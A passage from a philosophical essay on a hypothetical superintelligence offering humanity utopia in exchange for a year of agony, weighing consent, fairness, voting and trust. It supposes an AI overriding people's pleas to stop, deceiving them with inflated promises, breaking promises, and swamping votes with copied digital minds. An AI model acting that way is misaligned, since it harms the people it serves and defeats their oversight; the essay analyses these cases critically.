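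She also compares victims to a two-year-old who has painful heart surgery. The child can't understand the reasons for it but trusts its mother because she stays close. That trust makes sense if the surgery is the only way to save the child and nobody can do more to relieve the pain. A superintelligence that could anesthetize the child and didn't would not deserve that trust.

### The self that accepts and the self that begs

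Even if the utopia redeems the transition, Velleman doesn't think it makes the agony any less bad at the time. He argues that people have interests at each moment as well as interests in their lives as a whole, and that their interests in a whole life do not automatically override their interests at a given moment. Someone who accepts the offer for the sake of a better life therefore acts against the interests they will have during the transition.

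Nearly everyone who accepts the offer will want to take it back once the agony begins. One commenter on *The non-painless upload* argued that we should largely ignore that wish, because extreme pain may be the strongest emotional bias. Similarly, someone who knows they will want to drive home drunk after a party might give the host their keys beforehand, even though this goes against what they will want later.

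But unlike the drunk driver, who is wrong about being fit to drive, the person in agony is right about how the agony feels, and may well know more about it than they did when they accepted the trade. Experiments could test how well people predict their own pain. The begging reflects both bias and information, which are hard to separate.

The same commenter proposed a test in which Omega would pause the agony halfway through, offer the sufferer a cup of tea and as many years of therapy as needed, and then ask whether pressing the button had been the right choice. The commenter expected the answer to be yes. A critic had objected that choosing torture for a future self is a lot like choosing it for someone else, but agreed that this would remove the objection.

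An AI could run this test, but it should ask people whether they would do it all again from the beginning, rather than whether they want to continue. Six months into the base case, enduring the remaining half of the agony still brings the whole thousand years. The break-even rate for continuing is therefore 2,000, and with one day left it is about 365,000. People might sensibly choose to go on while believing that they should never have started.

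People who look back on suffering are biased too. Derek Parfit imagined a patient who wakes in hospital and can't remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most of us would hope for the ten hours, because they would be over. Gratitude in the utopia might likewise come mostly from relief that the transition is over, so it doesn't show that the people who suffered were wrong to beg for it to end.

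### Consent without a way out

Patients can normally withdraw their consent to treatment, but they can also make an advance directive, which sets out the treatments to give or withhold if they become unable to decide. An AI might treat acceptance of the offer as an advance directive and continue the suffering even when people begged it to stop.

The comparison with advance directives gives the AI's case only limited support. A directive takes effect only when the patient can no longer make the decision, and pain doesn't always take away that ability. Someone who asks a surgeon to stop because it hurts too much may fully understand the situation. People also mostly use directives to refuse treatment, often to avoid prolonged suffering, whereas accepting the offer would authorise a year of it.

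A closer comparison is a Ulysses contract, named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Some people with recurring mental illness use one to ask their doctors in advance to treat them during an episode even if they object. But their objection comes from the illness that the treatment is meant to relieve, whereas people in the transition object because of the suffering they agreed to.

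Both comparisons assume that the person who decides is the same person who later objects. If a year of agony changed someone so much that it broke the psychological links between their earlier and later selves, the earlier decision would be a choice about somebody else's life.

"You can't withdraw" might mean that nobody can stop the transition once it has begun. In that case, there is no later decision to continue that earlier consent would need to justify, and what matters is whether people understood beforehand that there would be no way out. It could also mean that the AI could stop but won't. Then it decides every day to ignore people who are begging it to stop, and the fact that they agreed once, before they knew what the agony was like, seems a weak excuse.

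Letting people leave whenever they liked would not solve the problem. If anyone could give up the utopia and sleep until the end of the year, almost everybody would probably do it in their worst hour, including many who would have changed their minds by the next morning. It would be better to stop the pain for a week each month, long enough for people's minds to clear, and then let each person decide whether to go on. The first decision would be the most informative, because people would know what a month of agony was like and would still have eleven to go.

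## Whether anyone may accept the offer for other people

In the base case, everyone who suffers also benefits. Suppose instead that only one person in a hundred suffers. Eighty million people go through the year of extreme suffering and then return to lives like their current ones, while the other 7.92 billion get their 1,000 happy years without suffering. The utopia contains 7.92 trillion happy person-years, against 80 million person-years of extreme suffering, so the break-even rate rises from 1,000 to 99,000. A total utilitarian should think this offer far better than the base case. Many other people will think it much worse, because the 80 million get nothing for what they endure.

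### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) argues that utilitarians reason about a whole society as if it were one person. A person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but Rawls says that applying this reasoning to a society fails to take seriously "the distinction between persons". Philosophers call this the separateness of persons objection. It holds that a benefit to one person does not compensate another for a harm. Rawls thinks that justice gives everyone an inviolability that "even the welfare of every one else cannot override".

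The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick raised the same objection in 1974. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he wrote that there is "no social entity" that makes a sacrifice for its own good, only individual people. If the 80 million suffer so that everyone else can be happy, the AI has used some people for the benefit of others, and talk about the good of humanity hides this.

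Utilitarians can reply that they never believed in a social entity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can start from the claim that it is rational to reduce burdens and increase benefits, whoever has them. Going to the dentist is then a special case in which the same person has both. An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981) adds that most people already think it better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one to, and worse for ten people to suffer a harm than for one to.

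Chappell and Meissner (2023) point out in *The Separateness of Persons Objection* that the people who would benefit are separate persons too, each living the only life they have. They deny that anyone could reasonably demand a veto over every trade-off that leaves them worse off. They quote Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who observe that anyone who supports taxing high earners to help people in need already accepts imposing costs on some people for the sake of others.

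A related complaint is that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable containers of happiness. Chappell and Meissner imagine a woman who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poisoned people and is as indifferent about which as she would be between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. They agree that her indifference is a moral mistake, but they think a utilitarian can avoid it by caring about each person separately and feeling torn. A utilitarian who accepted the offer should likewise regret the agony of the 80 million for their sake, even while believing that the happiness outweighed it.

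These replies show that it makes sense to weigh one person's gains against another's losses. They are less effective against Nozick's further claim that whoever imposes such a sacrifice wrongs the person who bears it. Taxpayers lose some money but keep control of their bodies and most of their lives, while people in a year of agony do not. Someone can therefore support taxes and still deny that anybody may put 80 million people through agony to build a utopia.

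Nozick thought of rights as constraints on harming people. On his view, you may not kill one innocent person even if that is the only way to stop someone else from killing three. So an AI could not justify torturing 80 million people on the grounds that a rival would otherwise torture 240 million. Nozick left open whether rights might give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". That exception might allow the AI to torture people to stop the rival, but it would hardly allow torture to avoid losing a utopia, since people who refuse the offer go on living much as before.

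In one chapter, Nozick allowed some violations of people's rights without their consent, as long as the violator compensated them enough to leave them no worse off. An AI could compensate the 80 million by letting them into the utopia after their year of agony. Anyone with an exchange rate below 1,000 would then come out ahead. By this reasoning, an AI could even put everyone through the base case without asking, if nobody's exchange rate was too high. But Nozick also wrote that a system of this kind "embodies the use of persons as means", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that compensation can make up for lost welfare without undoing the wrong of using someone.

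### Means and side effects

Many people think it is worse to use someone's suffering as a means than to cause the same suffering as a side effect. One test is whether the plan would still work if the victims were somewhere else. An AI that needs human subjects for painful experiments, or tortures hostages to make a government surrender, would fail without its victims. If its factories ruin the climate, the suffering is a side effect, because the plan would work just as well if nobody lived on the planet.

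The idea of using people can be stretched too far. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) criticized Rawls for suggesting that we treat people as mere means whenever we give priority to others who would benefit more. In one of his examples, two patients have pneumonia, but there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. Giving the drug to the first does not use the second patient's body or mind for anybody's benefit. Similarly, an AI that built a utopia with its own new resources, and let existing poverty continue for a year, would not be using the poor. Taking the farmland that people already lived on would be different, although Harsanyi thinks that even taking someone's property doesn't quite fit the natural meaning of "treating a person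 as a means".

Whether the suffering is a means to utopia or a side effect makes a difference to what the AI may do, but the victims' year is just as bad either way. People who give this distinction weight usually permit a harmful side effect only if it is unavoidable and in proportion to the good. A utopia of 7.92 trillion happy years might well be large enough, but if the AI could have kept people asleep during the transition, their agony was avoidable.

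### Why people walk away from Omelas

People often treat Omelas, the happy city that depends on one child's misery, as evidence about how much weight to give suffering. Jamie Mayerfeld, for example, uses William James's version of the bargain to support the view that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. Mogensen instead thinks readers sympathize with the people who leave Omelas because the city is wronging the child.

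Leaving is a strange way to make the world better, because the child goes on suffering. Citizens who thought her misery outweighed everybody else's happiness would have a reason to free her and let the city fall. Walking away makes more sense for people who don't want to be accomplices in a wrong.

To test this, Mogensen imagines that the child lives in a far-off country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, although rescuing her would destroy that happiness. He no longer has the same reaction, and doesn't judge that the city must give up its happiness to save her. Mayerfeld reports that his reaction to James's case persists even when nobody uses the victim as a means.

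Mogensen's version changes several things at once, including how far away the child is and whether people harm her or fail to rescue her. A more informative version would keep the child in Omelas and make her suffering a by-product. Suppose the machines that keep the city prosperous give off a sound that only she can hear and that causes her agony, and the city would be just as prosperous if she were deaf. Readers who find this much easier to accept than the original were probably reacting to the city's use of the child. Those who find it just as bad must have been reacting to something else, perhaps her suffering or the citizens' role in causing it.

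If Mogensen is right, we can infer little about someone's exchange rate from their horror at the one-in-a-hundred offer. They may think that the AI would wrong 80 million people and also that the world would be better afterwards.

Philosophers who write about human extinction similarly separate the process of dying out from the empty world that follows. If a superintelligence killed everyone, it would wrong 8 billion people, whatever we think of a world without humans. Some philosophers think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths along the way, so nothing bad would happen if everyone freely decided not to have children. Others think it would also be a loss, perhaps a far greater one, that future people never got to live. A few think an empty world would be better than ours, but most of them still oppose killing people to bring it about. Someone who longs for the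 utopia can likewise consistently reject the transition.

### Small benefits and large harms

T. M. Scanlon, a philosopher who rejects utilitarianism, imagines that a man named Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. We can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting a football match that a great many people are enjoying. Most people think we should help Jones no matter how many people are watching.

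This suggests that small benefits to many people can't always add up to outweigh a large harm to one. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argues that people's claims can be added together, but only if each is serious enough compared with the most serious claim on the other side. A million lost legs might then outweigh one death, but no number of sore throats could.

The effect of such a limit on the offer depends on how the AI divides the happiness. In the one-in-a-hundred version, each person who benefits gets 1,000 happy years. That is surely a serious claim, even compared with a year of agony, so someone who shares Voorhoeve's view can add these claims together and might accept. Suppose instead that the AI would torture one person for a year and give 8 billion people one extra happy hour each. The hours add up to about 900,000 happy years, so a total utilitarian with an exchange rate of 1,000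 should accept, but anyone who would interrupt the football broadcast to help Jones should probably refuse.

Derek Parfit, whose arguments Chappell and Meissner set out, thought that smaller benefits can add up, and that we should help Jones because he is much worse off than the viewers. He compared giving fifty more years of life to one adult with giving five more years to each of a million children with cancer. Helping the children is clearly better, although each of them gains less. But if being worse off gives someone only a finite amount of extra priority, enough viewers would still outweigh Jones. Chappell and Meissner suggest that defenders of adding up benefits can accept this and attribute any remaining discomfort to our inability to grasp very large numbers.

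Parfit also showed that limiting how far we add up small benefits to different people can leave everyone worse off. Suppose we would always give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. In a community of just over a million people, we make this choice once for each member, so everyone gains a year. If we had chosen the minutes every time, everyone would have gained over a million minutes, or about two years. Chappell and Meissner argue that each choice has the same value whether or not we repeat it, so giving the minutes must be better even if we choose only once.

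The same argument works for the offer. Suppose the AI makes the one-in-a-hundred offer a hundred times and picks a different hundredth of humanity each time. If people always accept, everyone suffers for one year and gets 99,000 happy years. But this looks acceptable because everyone who suffers also benefits from the other 99 rounds. If the AI makes the offer only once, the sufferers get nothing. So someone who cares about the separateness of persons can accept the series and refuse the single offer. They will deny that accepting one offer has the same value alone as it does in the series, because they care who gets the benefits as well as how large the benefits are.

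### An AI with strict prohibitions

Someone who thinks that nobody may impose this trade on people might want to build AIs that never will. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. He argues for these constraints mostly on grounds of safety and doesn't assume that morality itself contains them.

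If an AI wants to kill millions of innocent people, either it has worked out reasons that would make us want this too, or its goals are not what we intended. Barrington thinks the second explanation is much more likely. Suppose we initially put the chance that we would approve of a year of mass agony if we understood everything at one in a million, and the chance that the AI has a fault that would lead it to propose one at one in a hundred. If the AI then proposes one, a fault is about 10,000 times as likely as a justified plan. A strict prohibition would stop the AI in both cases, and we would rarely regret it.

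Barrington also wants to prevent harm by an AI that is right about what would be best. An AI that maximised well-being might see a reason to replace humans with digital minds that get far more well-being from the same resources. We could try to teach it that humans are more valuable than any number of such minds, but if that is false, the AI might discover the mistake or draw other dangerous conclusions from the false belief. An AI with a constraint could believe that the replacement would be better and still refuse to carry it out.

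Absolute prohibitions have trouble with small risks, as Huemer's objections to lexical views showed. Barrington proposes multiplying the seriousness of a violation by its probability and rounding the result. Suppose we count each tortured person as 1 and round to the nearest hundredth. A 0.4 percent chance of torturing one person then rounds to zero, so the AI may take that risk for a good enough reason. But a 0.4 percent chance of torturing 80 million people counts as 320,000, and the AI must not take it. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the AI has taken some risks, to stop it from splitting one large risk into many small ones.

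This rule has an odd consequence. In Barrington's example, Ronnie points a revolver at Amber with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line, firing will kill her, but not firing will lead to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is in line, firing will only frighten her. If Ronnie knew which chamber was in line, he should not fire in either case. But if he doesn't know, and a 1 percent risk of killing her rounds to zero, he should fire to prevent the possible deaths. Barrington accepts this result. An AI with such constraints might therefore sometimes have a reason not to find out whether its plan would hurt anybody.

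Much also depends on how people word the prohibition. Barrington warns that an AI forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they killed themselves. An AI forbidden to torture might let its factories ruin the harvest, and one forbidden to harm people without their consent would have a strong reason to get that consent by any means.

### Behind a veil of ignorance

People might judge the offer more fairly if they didn't know whether they would suffer or benefit. Rawls proposed choosing the basic rules of a society behind such a veil of ignorance, and Harsanyi had used much the same idea some years earlier. They disagreed about how a rational person behind the veil would choose.

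Harsanyi thought that whoever decides should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose whatever is best for them on average. They should accept the one-in-a-hundred offer if 0.99 times the benefit is greater than 0.01 times the harm. If the benefit is 1,000 happy years, that means accepting if fewer than 99,000 happy years would make up for the year of agony. This is the same break-even rate as before, because averaging over everyone's position gives the same answer as adding up everyone's well-being.

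Rawls recommended the maximin rule, which is to pick the choice whose worst possible outcome for you is least bad. Accepting could put you in agony for a year and refusing would leave you as you are, so under this rule you would refuse, however wonderful the utopia is and however few people suffer. Other rules fall between maximin and weighting each outcome by its probability. Cautious people might use one that gives the worst outcome more weight than its probability but still counts the others.

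| Weight given to the chance of suffering | Break-even rate |
|---|---|
| 1 percent (the actual chance, as Harsanyi recommends) | 99,000 |
| 2 percent | 49,000 |
| 10 percent | 9,000 |
| 50 percent | 1,000 |
| 100 percent (maximin) | 0 |

Harsanyi thought maximin was absurd. In his example, you live in New York and can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that you would have to fly to. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires you to stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash. You could also never cross a street. Chappell and Meissner add that, taken literally, the rule ranks giving a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth above preventing a nuclear war that would begin after that person's death.

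These examples show that we shouldn't ignore probabilities, but a one-in-a-hundred chance of a year of agony is far worse than the risk of an ordinary flight. If the chance were one in 10 million, 800 people would suffer, and many who would refuse the original offer from behind the veil might accept those terms.

Rawls held that people behind the veil of ignorance have no basis for estimating probabilities. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that they could use the odds if they had them, since knowing the odds wouldn't make anyone less impartial. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* disputes this, citing Rawls's claim that the right principle for regulating a thing depends on its nature. The dispute matters here because the AI would presumably announce the odds.

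Maximin also favors the base case over the one-in-a-hundred version. In the base case, the worst position is a year of agony followed by 1,000 happy years. If that is better overall than an ordinary life, someone who follows maximin should accept the base case but refuse the one-in-a-hundred version, even though 99 percent of people don't suffer in it. If refusal leaves some children to live short lives of constant pain that the utopia would prevent, the worst position may be worse under refusal, and maximin would then support accepting both versions.

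Even if everyone would accept the offer behind the veil, nobody has agreed to it. One of the 80 million could fairly object that nobody asked them, even if they would have accepted without knowing who they were. An AI could avoid this objection by asking people first and choosing the sufferers afterwards. Everyone would then really face the one-in-a-hundred chance that they agreed to.

### Votes, lotteries and volunteers

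If acceptance had to be unanimous, the offer would almost certainly be rejected. Even if only one person in a million objected, there would be 8,000 objectors. Any one of them could deprive everyone else of 1,000 happy years, which seems too much power over other people's lives. But it is much easier to defend letting people veto their own year of agony than letting them veto their taxes.

Majority rule has the opposite problem. If 90 percent of 8 billion people vote for the base case, 800 million people go through a year of agony they voted against. In the one-in-a-hundred version, a random draw would select about 8 million of those who voted no. A majority would mean even less if the AI announced the victims before the vote, because all 80 million could vote no and the offer would still pass with 99 percent approval.

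A lottery gives everyone the same chance of suffering, which is fairer than choosing the poor or the unpopular. But it only determines who will suffer, not whether anyone has the right to make them suffer. If it would be wrong to torture 80 million people chosen by a government, it would also be wrong to torture 80 million chosen at random by a computer.

In the one-in-a-hundred version, the AI could draw only from people who had agreed to take part. If the 90 percent who voted yes were all willing, each would face a 1 in 90 chance of being drawn instead of 1 in 100. If only half of humanity were willing, the chance would be 1 in 50. Those who support the offer can therefore spare everyone else by accepting a slightly greater risk themselves. If they are unwilling, their support probably depends on somebody else's suffering.

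People behind the veil might also choose this rule. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) suggests that most people would rather have guaranteed power over their own life than a 10 percent chance of power over ten people's lives. Someone who feels this way has a reason to want a say over their own suffering, even if a majority vote would give them a better chance of reaching the utopia.

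Using only volunteers has problems too. Parents might volunteer to improve their children's chances, and people who are already desperate might volunteer because they have little to lose. It also works only if the AI can choose who suffers, which it can do if it needs subjects for experiments, but not if it ruins the climate for everybody. Volunteering is therefore most practical when the AI uses people as means, which is also when many people think their consent matters most. In the base case everyone has to suffer, so accepting only volunteers would require everyone to agree, unless the AI could keep those who refused safely asleep.

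### Those who cannot answer

About 2 billion people are under 15. A random draw from all of humanity would put about 20 million of them through the year of agony. Leaving them out would raise everyone else's chance of being chosen from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 75, and most adults would probably accept that increase.

Parents can agree to painful treatment for a child when the child will benefit. In the base case, a parent might reason that 1,000 happy years are worth a year of agony, though it is hard to imagine a parent saying this to a three-year-old. In the one-in-a-hundred version, a child who suffers gets nothing in return, so parents could not defend the choice as good for that child.

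Animals can't understand the offer. A human guardian could speak for them and ask whether each animal would gain overall, but nobody could explain to a cow why it was suffering. If the utopia does nothing for animals, their suffering during the transition raises the same objection as the suffering of the 80 million.

Future people can't vote on the offer either. People who would exist only because of the utopia would probably be glad that everyone accepted it, but counting their gratitude as consent would favour almost any plan that created enough happy people.

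Digital minds might be able to vote, but an AI could copy them. Bostrom and colleagues describe how quickly the copies could outnumber human voters. Society would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or let those with the most resources gain influence by making copies. A superintelligence that wanted its offer to pass could create 10 billion supporters before polling day. So before the AI makes the offer, people would need to decide who may vote.

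### Consent to an overwhelming power

Consent often makes an otherwise wrong act acceptable, as when a surgeon operates or two boxers fight. Bostrom and colleagues think consent could no longer do this if someone built a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. With such an AI, even the agreement of all 8 billion people would show only how persuasive it was.

One proposal treats consent as valid only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian approved the agreement on their behalf. These safeguards resemble the protection we already give to children and to adults with cognitive impairments. But the adviser would have to be nearly as capable as the superintelligence, and people would have to trust it. If the only AI able to build such an adviser is the one making the offer, the safeguard protects people very little. It would help more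 if independent developers had built several advisers before the offer was made.

Someone can also fail to consent freely without being deceived. Suppose a traveller is dying of thirst, and the owner of the only well will give her water if she agrees to a beating. She may be right to agree, but the owner still wrongs her. If the AI could build the utopia without the suffering but refuses to, it is in the owner's position. If the suffering is unavoidable, the AI is more like a surgeon offering a terrible operation. People would need to know which is true to judge how much their consent counts.

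They would also need to be able to refuse safely. If an AI can put 8 billion people through a year of agony, people could fear what will happen if they say no, even if it never threatens them. The AI could make refusal safer by giving up some of its power before the vote or by letting people vote secretly, though it might be hard to keep votes secret from a superintelligence.

An AI might even say that it doesn't need a vote because it can predict how everyone would answer. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this possibility in general terms. Political participation brings in more information and helps decisions reflect many people's interests, but a superintelligence might be able to do both without asking anybody. Participation might also be valuable in itself, though people could come to see it as "quaint and perverse" if their involvement only made decisions worse. Bostrom and colleagues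 leave the question open. An accurate prediction might be enough for most political decisions, but it seems not to be enough for a year of agony, because a doctor who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask.

Bostrom and colleagues list qualities that decisions about superintelligence should have, but they do not propose a voting rule. They say that whoever governs the transition to superintelligence should have uncommon wisdom and technical understanding, and be ready to rethink familiar rules that no longer fit. They should also be able to act quickly, or slow events down enough for people to decide. For an offer like this one, slowing down seems much better. The main drawback is that some people would die before the utopia began.

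The paper also supports giving individuals substantial rights and power. It notes that international law has some rules that no state may set aside, which are generally thought to include bans on torture, slavery and genocide. If the transition counted as torture, a government could not lawfully accept it for its citizens, even if a referendum approved it.

Bostrom and colleagues want everyone exposed to the dangers of superintelligence to share in the benefits. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still bear her share of the risk. If fairness entitles her to compensation for a risk, it must entitle the 80 million to at least as much for a year of agony. An AI that gave the utopia to everyone except them would violate this principle, even though including them would add only about 1 percent to the number of people it provided for.

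## Whether the promise of utopia should be believed

Every version of the offer so far has assumed that the AI keeps its word. But people would suffer first and find out afterwards. Let *p* be the probability that the utopia arrives as promised, and suppose that if it doesn't, people go through the year of agony and then return to their ordinary lives. The base case is then worth accepting only if

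*p* × 1,000 > exchange rate.

Someone with an exchange rate of 200 needs *p* to be above 20 percent. At a rate of 900, they need *p* to be above 90 percent. At 1,000 or more, they should refuse however much they trust the AI.

The AI might also keep only part of its promise. With a 15 percent chance of the full 1,000 years and a 50 percent chance of 100 years, the expected total is 200 happy years, so the offer just breaks even at a rate of 200.

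The rule is too lenient if an AI that lied about the reward might also have lied about the length of the transition. If a broken promise means ten years of agony instead of one, the required *p* at a rate of 200 rises from 20 percent to about 71 percent. If the agony lasts forty years, it rises to about 91 percent. If a broken promise instead means death after one year of agony, the required *p* rises only to about 23 percent, even if each person loses forty years as good as those in the utopia.

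### The demand as evidence

People should trust an AI less once it asks for mass suffering, whatever they thought of it before. Suppose, for illustration, that they first consider it equally likely to be benevolent or deceptive. Suppose also that 1 percent of benevolent AIs would demand mass suffering, because it is rarely a technical necessity, and that 20 percent of deceptive AIs would. Out of 1,000 AIs of each kind, 10 benevolent ones and 200 deceptive ones would make the demand, so an AI that makes it has a 10 in 210, or about 5 percent, chance of being benevolent.

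If benevolent AIs always deliver and deceptive ones never do, *p* is also about 5 percent, and only people with an exchange rate below about 48 should accept. If a benevolent AI has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, that limit falls to 38. For *p* to be 20 percent, people would have to be 83 percent sure that the AI was benevolent before it mentioned suffering. For *p* to be 90 percent, they would have to be more than 99 percent sure.

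Only the ratio of the two made-up figures matters, and the 20 percent is easy to dispute, because a deceptive AI that wanted people to cooperate would do better to promise a painless utopia. It might ask openly for suffering only if it needed people awake and obedient, for example as workers during a war. But even if just 2 percent of deceptive AIs would make the demand, the chance that this one is benevolent is only a third. The demand would be evidence of benevolence only if deceptive AIs made it less often than benevolent ones. That seems unlikely, because an AI that is going to cause suffering anyway gains by claiming that the suffering is necessary for something good, while a benevolent AI can usually find another way.

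### What would make the promise more credible

The most direct check would be to find out what the AI intends, but as of late 2026 nobody can do this reliably, even for much weaker systems. People would have to judge the promise largely by what the AI did.

The superintelligence could prove its ability by building a small part of the utopia, such as by reversing ageing in volunteers or making one city very happy for twenty years. This would answer doubts about its competence but not its honesty, because a capable deceiver could give the same demonstration.

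Giving everyone part of the promised benefits in advance is better evidence, provided a deceiver would lose more by doing so than a benevolent AI would. Suppose 90 percent of benevolent AIs would deliver a large share of the benefits before asking anyone to suffer, and 30 percent of deceptive ones would. If the AI does this, the odds that it is benevolent triple from 1:20 to 3:20, and *p* rises from about 5 percent to 13 percent. A second delivery probably wouldn't triple the odds again, because a deceiver patient enough to make the first would be likely to make the second.

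Getting some of the promised benefits in advance is worthwhile even if it proves nothing. If everyone got 200 extra happy years before the transition, someone with an exchange rate of 200 would break even, even if the AI broke every later promise. The AI may reply that it can't provide benefits early because only the transition would give it the means. That could be true, but the more it delivers beforehand, the harder it is to see why it needs the transition.

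A right to stop changes the calculation most. Suppose people can check after one month whether the AI is doing what it promised, and call off the transition if it isn't. If the AI is a deceiver, they then suffer a month of agony instead of a year, and at an exchange rate of 200 they can accept at any *p* above about 2 percent. The 5 percent that was left after the demand is therefore enough. If the check misses half of the deceivers, however, the threshold rises to 12 percent.

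People must also be able to stop the transition without the AI's help. If the AI controls the power stations, the hospitals and the off switch, its promise to let people stop is no more reliable than its promise of utopia.

### Earlier promises of a perfect society

In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address in Brussels, the philosopher Karl Popper argued against planning politics backwards from an ideal society. Science can't settle which ideal is right, so people with different ideals may end up fighting like rival religions. Reaching the ideal also takes decades, and planners who need everyone to keep to the same goal for that long will be tempted to silence their critics. If the goal changes in the meantime, earlier sacrifices may turn out to have led in the wrong direction.

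Popper wanted people to fight concrete evils such as poverty and disease rather than pursue utopia. People know these evils from experience and can agree about them fairly easily, whereas they know ideal goods "only from our dreams and from the dreams of our poets and prophets". He insisted that we must not sacrifice any generation to an ideal of happiness "that may never be realized", and that promising more happiness, or happiness for more generations, does not justify the sacrifice.

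He argued partly that we should never balance one person's misery against another's happiness. That has little force in the base case, where the same people experience both. A one-year transition also leaves less time for goals to drift. But his point about evidence applies in full, because everyone knows roughly what agony is, while they know the utopia only from a description by the AI seeking their agreement.

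Another reason to be unmoved by a bigger promise is that a deceiver can make one as easily as a smaller one. If the AI offered a million happy years instead of a thousand, someone with an exchange rate of 200 would have to accept at any *p* above 1 in 5,000. A deceiver who knew this could promise enough years to make them accept. People can protect themselves by lowering *p* as the promise grows. If *p* falls in proportion to the number of years promised, the deceiver gains nothing by exaggerating.

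In *A Message to the 21st Century* (1994), Isaiah Berlin blamed the worst horrors of the twentieth century on the conviction that a perfect society is within reach. He argued that people who really believe this must think any sacrifice is justified, so they will try persuasion, then laws, then force and, if necessary, terror. Berlin thought the belief was false because good things conflict. Complete liberty is incompatible with complete equality, and justice with mercy, so any society has to give up some of one to get more of another. He warned that idealists who deny this keep inflicting suffering and eventually forget the goal it was meant to serve.

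If Berlin is right, *p* has to include the chance that people would recognise what the AI builds as a utopia. An AI could give everyone a thousand contented years without freedom and, by its own standards, keep its promise. But the base case requires only very happy years, not perfect ones, and a society full of compromises might provide them.

In a dialogue in *From the Other Shore* (1850), by the Russian socialist Alexander Herzen, a speaker asks whether people now alive should be statues holding up a floor for others to dance on some day. The speaker, who may not express Herzen's settled view, calls an infinitely distant goal a trap and wants goals to be at least as close as a worker's wage. The superintelligence's offer meets this standard better than most revolutions did, because the utopia has a starting date and people will know within a year whether they have been cheated.

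China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, came with a promise much like the AI's. One of its slogans offered ten thousand years of happiness for three years of hard struggle. The government merged farms into communes and set millions of farmers to making steel. By most estimates, the famine that followed killed 15 million to 45 million people, in a country of about 650 million. Officials claimed a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the real figure was about 200 million, and the state kept collecting grain as if the claims were true. People who could see that the plan was failing had good reason to keep quiet. China grew much richer later, but only after it broke up the communes.

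Someone who wants to accept the offer can fairly point out that other terrible transitions did lead to something better. The American Civil War killed about 700,000 people and ended slavery for about 4 million. In the 1840s, life expectancy at birth in Manchester and Liverpool was below 30, and people born in Britain today can expect to live to about 80.

But neither success looks much like the superintelligence's offer. Slavery was the kind of concrete evil that Popper wanted people to fight. Nobody asked the mill workers of Manchester to suffer so that their great-great-grandchildren could be healthy, and the workers got little of the benefit. Suffering has often come before improvement, but the people who demanded it in advance for the sake of a perfect society have a very poor record.

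### The next sacrifice

Popper also noticed that the argument for sacrificing the present to a better future can be used again when that future arrives. Suppose the transition ends and the AI says that one more year of agony would make the utopia a thousand times larger. The reasoning that justified the first year implies that people should accept again, and if they accept every time such an offer is made, they never get any of the happiness.

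A common reply is that the universe is finite, so there must be a last and largest utopia. On the figures used earlier, 10²² reachable stars could each support 10²⁵ minds, which would make 10⁵⁰ happy person-years if each mind were happy for 1,000 years. The base case starts from 8 trillion person-years. The series would end after about a dozen rounds if each sacrifice multiplied the total by 1,000, but it would take about 8,600 rounds if each added only 1 percent. At a year a round, nearly 300 generations could live and die in agony before the series ended.

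Delay also makes the reward less certain. If each round has a 90 percent chance of going as planned, the chance that all twelve do is about 28 percent. At 50 percent a round, it is about 1 in 4,000.

People could avoid the regress by enjoying each utopia before they consider the next sacrifice, which in the base case means taking their 1,000 years first. But an AI that accepts sacrifices whenever the total gain is large enough has a reason to break this agreement as soon as it finds a bigger project. It can sincerely intend to build the utopia when it makes the offer and change its plan a year later without changing its values. Its promise is credible only if it cares about keeping promises even when breaking them would produce more happiness.

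### The gamble of building superintelligence

People disagree about whether to take a real gamble, risking everyone's life for a much longer and better one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is misleading, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

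His model considers only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for good, they would live for about 1,400 more years. Suppose that launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching then increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be about 33 percent.

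Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The formula then supports a launch that is certain to kill 96 percent of humanity, because the survivors would live 1,400 years each, which brings the average across everyone to 56 years. Many people who would accept a launch that gave everyone the same risk of death would refuse this one, just as many would refuse to put 80 million people through agony to benefit the rest.

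Most of the paper is about when to launch. While people wait, about 2.5 percent of them die each year, but safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait if the risk today is 20% | Best wait if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
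| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

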